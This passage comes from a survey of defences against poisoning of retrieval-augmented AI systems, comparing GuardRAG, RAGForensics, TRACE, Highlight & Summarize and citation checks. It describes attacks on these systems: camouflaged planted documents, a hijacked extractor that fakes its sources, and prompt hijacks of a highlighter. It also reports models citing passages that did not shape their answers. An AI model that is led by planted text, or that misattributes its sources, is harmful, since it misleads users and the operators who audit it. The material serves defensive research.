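TrustRAG did worse, perhaps because a document that explains away a conflict looks less suspicious than one that only contradicts the model's internal knowledge. RobustRAG's result on HotpotQA was probably weaker because that dataset's questions require facts from several passages, so many unpoisoned passages don't contain enough to answer a question alone. The figures may be somewhat high, because the researchers counted any mention of the false claim as a successful attack.

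### Many documents that don't look alike

*CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attacks the majority itself by planting ten documents per question. The documents mix false statements with ordinary content and are made less similar to one another to get past filters that look for clusters of near-identical text.

RobustRAG offered little protection because planted documents made up at least half of those retrieved. The attacker had added only 1,000 documents for 100 questions, which was between 0.011% and 0.037% of the store, depending on the question set.

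This weakens Tan and colleagues' argument that poisoning enough of the retrieved text would be too expensive. It doesn't refute the argument, because the researchers could freely add documents to a test collection and didn't measure the cost of planting them on real websites.

Jung and colleagues also tested the attack on two commercial models with HotpotQA questions. Averaged over the defences, the attack succeeded on 61.8% of questions with GPT-5.4-mini and 55.1% with Claude Haiku 4.5. Both are smaller models, so the results don't show how the strongest models of autumn 2026 would do.

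TrustRAG was the best defence against the attack, but it performed badly when Jung and colleagues tested it without planted documents on NeoQA, a set of questions about fictional events that a model can't answer from memory. It removed 91.5% of the retrieved documents, and accuracy fell from 29.1% to 5.8%. A company's private files would pose a similar problem, because the model can't compare them with anything it learned in training.

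A fact extractor might remove much of the variation that makes poisoned pages look independent. Ten pages with different wording and surrounding content could all produce the record "pump, warranty period, 10 years". But an auditor that rewards agreement would count these records as support for one another, rather than as a possible sign of poisoning.

### GuardRAG: treating close agreement as suspicious

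PRA-RAG accepts a cluster if it is large enough, whereas *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) treats clustering as a sign of poisoning. In the latter paper's preliminary analysis of 900 attacked questions, the planted documents were closer to one another than to the genuine ones in 896 cases.

Their defence, released in October 2026, retrieves ten passages instead of five. When two passages have an embedding similarity of 0.98 or more, it keeps only the higher-ranked one. It then groups the remaining passages by similarity and scores every group of three or more:

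suspicion = relevance × log(size + 1) × compactness

Relevance is the group's similarity to the question, and compactness is higher when its passages lie closer together. The system removes the group with the highest score and gives the rest to the model.

Averaged across six models, attacks with five planted documents per question in the style of PoisonedRAG succeeded on 4.0% of questions in HotpotQA, 0.8% in Natural Questions and 8.0% in MS MARCO. A version that also optimised the documents for the retriever succeeded on 16.2% of questions in MS MARCO. The system mistakenly removed up to 10% of honest documents. These are very good results against an attack that would leave RobustRAG without an honest majority. But the planted documents in these tests formed tight groups, and CamoDocs is designed to avoid forming such groups.

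Honest pages can form tight groups too. Suppose four dealers slightly reword the manufacturer's description of the pump's two-year warranty, and one planted page gives the warranty as "10 years". The dealers' pages are relevant, numerous and similar, so the system could remove all four and leave the planted page. To avoid removing honest evidence, Jiao and colleagues limit how far apart grouped passages can be and never remove a group of fewer than three. Neither rule distinguishes a tight group copied from an honest source from one copied from a dishonest source.

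The rule for near-duplicates carries a different risk. The system could treat a manual and an altered copy as duplicates and discard the manual whenever the copy ranked higher. Patil's altered passages had average similarities of about 0.998, well above the cut-off, although Jiao and colleagues use another embedding model, which may behave differently. It is reasonable to count word-for-word copies of a manual once, because they add little evidence. Comparing extracted values before removing duplicates would prevent an altered copy from replacing the manual, because "2 years" and "10 years" would remain separate records.

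### What would make agreement informative

Agreement is evidence for a claim only if the sources would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. Suppose an honest page would say "10 years" with a probability of 0.9 if that were the true warranty and 0.1 if it weren't. One such page multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by nine:

odds after = odds before × (0.9 / 0.1)

If one page multiplies the odds that a claim is true by nine, three pages whose authors checked the claim separately multiply the odds by 9 × 9 × 9 = 729. If two of the authors copied the third, the three pages multiply the odds only by nine. If an attacker wrote all three pages and would have written them whether or not the claim was true, they leave the odds unchanged.

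A system should therefore count independent origins rather than documents. In the pump example, the dealer probably copied the figure from the manufacturer, so the two honest pages would count as one origin. The three planted pages may also have one origin, and counting can't settle that tie.

Knowing who published each page can settle whether a claim is true. For example, a manufacturer sets the warranty on its product, so its statement of the terms should outweigh any number of pages from other publishers. Yu and colleagues suggest three additions to their Auditor for future work: information about the authority of sources, checks against outside knowledge bases, and cryptographically signed documents.

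The Auditor could count support only from publishers on an approved list that included the manufacturer and the dealer. The "10 years" records would then have no support and a risk of 0.8, even if an attacker planted a hundred more pages. But records from an honest publisher that wasn't on the list would be treated the same way. In the LightRAG thesis, a similar list stopped most attacks but also blocked the text of a genuine amendment that nobody had added to the list.

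This approach works only if attackers can't impersonate approved publishers. Xiang and colleagues chose not to rely on search rankings or timestamps, because attackers can manipulate both. A digital signature is much harder to fake. The publisher creates it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the document came from the holder of the secret key and hasn't changed since. The operator still has to know which public key belongs to the manufacturer and decide what to do with the many pages that have no signature.

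A signature can cover the date as well as the text, so a newer signed statement could replace the signed manual if the manufacturer really did extend the warranty to 10 years last week. This would work even if every dealer's page still listed "2 years".

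## What citations add and what they cannot show

An approved list or a digital signature helps only if each fact record can be traced to the document it came from. A citation makes this possible by pointing from the record to its source passage. With citations, auditors can count and weigh sources, software can check that the passage contains the recorded fact, and investigators can find the document responsible for a wrong answer. A system also needs citations to attach source warnings like those in Schlichtkrull's tests.

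### Who fills in the source field

The Cordon-MAS Extractor itself fills in the source of each record, so a planted page that hijacks the Extractor could make it attribute "10 years" to the manufacturer's manual. A list of approved sources would then let the record through, and anyone who later investigated the wrong answer would blame the manual. This is an argument from the design, and nobody seems to have tested it.

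The remedy is to run the extractor once per passage and have ordinary software add the passage's identifier, web address and retrieval date from its own log. Ten passages then need ten model calls instead of one, though the calls are short and can run at the same time.

The log records where the system found a page, which may not show who wrote it. If the planted page claims to come from the manufacturer, the attacker wrote that claim too, so the system should identify the publisher by the web address or a signature. On a shared wiki, all editors publish under the same address, so the operator would also need the edit history.

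### Highlight and Summarize

*Highlight & Summarize* (Cherubin and Paverd, 2025), a design Microsoft released in August 2025, shows how software can check quotations. Cherubin and Paverd designed it to protect company chatbots from hostile users, who might try to talk a chatbot into offering a discount or doing unrelated work. They assume that the company has checked its documents and can trust them. They state that they don't defend against poisoning, where the user is honest and the documents are suspect.

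Their system works in three steps.

1. A model called the highlighter reads the question and the retrieved documents, and copies out the passages that help to answer it.
2. Software looks for each copied passage in the documents. It tolerates small copying errors, with a similarity threshold of 95 out of 100, and passes on the document's own words in place of the model's copy.
3. A second model, the summarizer, receives only those words. It guesses what question they answer and writes a reply, without ever seeing the user's question.

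For poisoning, the useful part is the second step, and restoring the original words matters more than the threshold. Suppose an extractor misquotes the pump manual as "The pump carries a warranty of 10 years from the date of purchase." A common measure of similarity is

similarity = 2 × matching characters / total characters in both texts

The manual's sentence has 65 characters, the misquotation has 66, and 64 characters match. The similarity is 128/131, or about 98%, so the misquotation passes. In Microsoft's design this does no harm, because the summarizer receives the manual's sentence with "2 years" in it. A pipeline that used the threshold only to accept or reject quotations would let the wrong figure through.

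Fact records need one more check, because a record's value isn't a sentence from the document. The extractor could quote a supporting sentence with each record, and code could confirm that the sentence is in the passage and contains the value. This would catch most invented or distorted values, including a "10 years" record that cites the honest manual. Cordon-MAS has no such check. Its records contain no quotations, and its Auditor can't open the passages. The quotation should go to the checking code and the log but not to the decider, because if the page was planted, the attacker wrote the quotation.

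Cherubin and Paverd also set a minimum length for quotations. Without one, a user could ask the highlighter to pick out scattered words from a reimbursement policy that together said the user had won a voucher. Requiring at least five consecutive words blocked their example, and even with a minimum of ten, about 99% of the extracts in the worst-affected version still qualified. The rule does nothing against a poisoner, who can write the whole false sentence, but it helps against careless extraction. A longer quotation is more likely to include a "not" that reverses the meaning, although code that only searches for the value would still miss it.

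The split worked against the attacks it was designed for. The researchers tried 1,028 prompts known to make a model send an unauthorised email. When they gave the highlighter the email tool for the test, the prompts hijacked it 93% of the time, but none succeeded against the full system.

In the pipeline's most accurate version, one call answers the question, a second finds text to support the answer, and the summarizer then writes the reply. This version was right on 95% of questions about invented people and events, compared with 94% for ordinary RAG, and on 89% of biomedical questions, compared with 86%. It took 8.7 seconds per question, compared with 0.8 for ordinary RAG. Cherubin and Paverd write that it also came out ahead in head-to-head ratings, but their table shows it slightly behind ordinary RAG on the invented subjects and well behind on the biomedical questions.

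The same version did very badly on questions the document could not answer, which made up about a tenth of those on invented subjects. Ordinary RAG declined to answer only 24% of these, and the version with two highlighting calls declined just 1%. It nearly always found something to quote, so a quotation can match the document exactly and still not answer the question.

### A correct citation to a false page

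The planted pump page would pass every check described so far, because these checks show only that a document contains a claim. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) likewise note in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that a wrong answer can have a correct citation.

One question in Yu and colleagues' SciFact tests concerned the claim that CDCA, a bile acid, increases energy expenditure. They list this claim as false. The undefended system answered that it was true and cited the planted document, so a user would have seen a confident answer with a source. RobustRAG also answered that the claim was true and described it as supported by the documents.

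In the tests where Yu and colleagues counted citations of planted documents instead of judging the answers, they reported a correlation above 0.9 between the two measures. For these systems, a citation to the planted page usually meant that the attack had worked. That might not hold for a model that discusses its evidence, since it could cite the planted page to reject it.

### Whether the cited passage produced the answer

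A model can also cite a passage that had no effect on its answer. It might have learned in training that a pump has a two-year warranty, answer "2 years", and then find a passage containing that figure to cite. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. By their definition, a citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also helped cause the model to make the statement.

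The researchers tested whether a model relies on the sources it cites, using Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. The model first answered questions from the Natural Questions dataset. The researchers then took a phrase for which it had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", added the bare phrase to a different document, and asked the question again. A couple of words without context aren't evidence for anything, so a model that relied on its sources shouldn't cite that document for the phrase.

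| Document that received the phrase | How often the model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A document it had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A document it had cited for something else | 55% |

These figures cover the 63% to 70% of cases in which the model repeated its original statement. They suggest that it often chose citations by matching words.

Wallat and colleagues summarise the result as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, which overstates it. The experiment measured how often the model cited a document to which the researchers had added a phrase to attract a citation, and the rate for ordinary citations could be much lower. It also tested only a compressed version of one 2024 model, and adding the phrase may itself have changed how the model reached its answer.

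Unfaithful citations matter after an attack because removing the cited page may leave in place the page that influenced the answer. An extract-then-decide pipeline can avoid this if the decider is ordinary code. If the code picks the most common value, the records with that value determine the answer, so citing them is faithful by construction. A language model decider can still answer from memory and cite whichever record agrees. An operator could test for this by removing the cited records and running the question again, but the answer may also stay the same if other records support it.

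### What citations do to readers

Citations are supposed to let readers check an answer, but most readers don't. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate how much they trusted the answers. Each person saw zero, one or five citations per answer. For some of those who saw citations, the researchers swapped in random links from other people's questions.

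People trusted answers with citations more, and one citation raised trust as much as five. They trusted answers with random citations less than those with relevant ones but, according to Ding and colleagues, still more than those with none. Participants checked a citation on only 193 (about 10%) of the 1,976 answers that had any, and more than half of the people who saw citations never checked one. Even these figures may overstate how many cited pages they read, because hovering over a citation was enough to show its address.

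Checking was associated with lower trust, but this doesn't show that checking exposes bad answers. People may have checked the answers they already doubted, which the theory behind the study predicts because it treats monitoring as a sign of distrust.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a much larger, preregistered experiment with 4,927 participants representative of American adults. They read answers taken from Google's AI Overviews on nine topics, including gun control and vaccine schedules. Adding reference links increased their trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. The effect was the same whether the links were valid or were broken, invalid or made up, and it was larger among people with less education.

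The two experiments gave different results on whether bad links lose some of their effect. This may be because the random links in the smaller study usually led to an unrelated subject, which a reader could sometimes tell from the address alone.

Li and Aral also tested coloured highlighting that showed the system's confidence in each part of its answer. The highlighting lowered trust whether the confidence was high or low. Displaying a risk score beside each fact might therefore make readers doubt the correct facts too.

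Neither experiment tested a working link to a page containing the false claim, which is what a poisoned document provides. A customer who opens the planted pump page will find the same 10-year warranty that the assistant reported. Checking the citation makes the false answer more convincing unless the customer also investigates who runs the website. In the smaller study, even the relevant links weren't the chatbot's sources. The researchers found them by searching the web for the answer after the model had written it, so none of them was faithful by Wallat and colleagues' definition.

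### Tracing a wrong answer with RAGForensics

When a user reports a wrong answer, the operator needs to find every planted document behind it, because any that remain can mislead the next user. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAGForensics, a system built to find these documents, starting from the question and the reported answer.

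1. It retrieves the five passages closest to the question.
2. It asks a language model, about one passage at a time, whether the passage pushes the reader towards the reported answer. The model has to ignore whether the answer is true.
3. It removes the passages that do and retrieves again from what is left.
4. It stops once it has found five passages that don't push towards the answer.

The researchers tested three attacks on three question sets, with five planted texts per question, and collected 50 wrong answers for each pairing of attack and question set. For comparison, they asked the model that had written each answer which passages it had used, and treated those as the planted ones. This is close to relying on the model's own citations. The table shows the results for the version of PoisonedRAG that has no access to the retriever.

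| Question set | Planted texts missed, model's own account | Planted texts missed, RAGForensics | Honest texts blamed, model's own account | Honest texts blamed, RAGForensics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 19.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| HotpotQA | 22.5% | 2.8% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| MS-MARCO | 33.3% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% |

The model rarely named an honest text wrongly, but it left out between a fifth and a third of the planted ones. When several texts make the same false claim, the model can answer without mentioning all of them. An operator who deleted only the texts it named would have left at least one planted text in place for many questions. The model did much better on injected instructions, missing at most 1.6%.

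RAGForensics kept its accuracy when the attacker planted up to 40 texts per question. It missed at most 4.7% of planted texts even when the attacker added the correct answer to each one to make it look harmless. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't trace attacks that cause random wrong answers instead of one chosen in advance. RAGForensics would probably also miss the attack in *InceptionRAG*, which splits a falsehood across two passages, because it judges each passage alone.

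False reports look like a more serious weakness, because the method assumes that the reported answer is wrong. If an attacker reports "2 years" as an error, the model will correctly find that the manual and the dealer's page support "2 years", and the system will remove both. Zhang and colleagues test for mistakes that poisoning didn't cause by asking the question again after the removals. If the answer is the same, the system concludes that there was no attack. Here the answer would change to "10 years", which would seem to confirm that the removed pages were malicious. An operator should therefore have someone verify that the reported answer is wrong before deleting anything.

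### Raising the alarm before anyone complains

A newer method doesn't wait for a report. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, released a detector called TRACE in June 2026. It looks for words that have an unusually strong effect on the model and recur across the retrieved documents. For each token x, it calculates

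influence(x) = ‖∇ₓ log P(y | text)‖

Here y is a fixed opening such as "Yes, the answer is:", and the formula measures how much a tiny change to the token's internal representation would change the probability of that opening. TRACE takes the most influential words in each document, leaves out common words and words from the question, and keeps phrases that recur in several documents. It then repeats the calculation with each phrase in place of the opening and raises an alarm if influential words still recur.

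On its most sensitive setting, TRACE detected more than 90% of attacks for nearly all of the six small models tested. On its strictest setting, it raised false alarms on fewer than 10% of clean questions, but no single setting achieved both. Averaged over three of the models, the balanced setting detected about 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on about 13% of clean questions. The sensitive setting also identified at least part of the attacker's answer about 90% of the time on Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, and more than 70% of the time on HotpotQA.

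A false alarm rate of 13% is high for a system that is rarely attacked. If an attacker targeted 10 questions out of 10,000, TRACE would detect about 9 of them and raise more than 1,300 false alarms.

Chen and colleagues report that TRACE detected more attacks than RAGForensics and took about one second per question on two of three models, where RAGForensics took five to nine. They used the sensitive setting for this comparison and didn't compare false alarms. TRACE also needs access to the model's internal calculations, which companies that sell access to their models usually don't provide, whereas RAGForensics works with any model that answers questions.

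TRACE can raise false alarms when honest sources agree. Chen and colleagues assembled 17 sets of clean passages, each with at least three passages supporting the right answer, and ran them through three models. TRACE raised an alarm in 20 of the 51 runs, and in 16 of those it flagged the correct answer as suspicious. They acknowledge that TRACE can't distinguish honest agreement from malicious agreement, a weakness it shares with GuardRAG.

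An extract-then-decide pipeline with a complete log makes much of this work unnecessary. The operator looks up the records that gave the decider the value "10 years", follows their pointers to the planted page, and searches for anything else from the same publisher. As the LightRAG thesis found, deleting the page isn't enough if the system stores records extracted from it for later questions. If every stored record has a pointer to its source, the operator can delete the false records along with the page.
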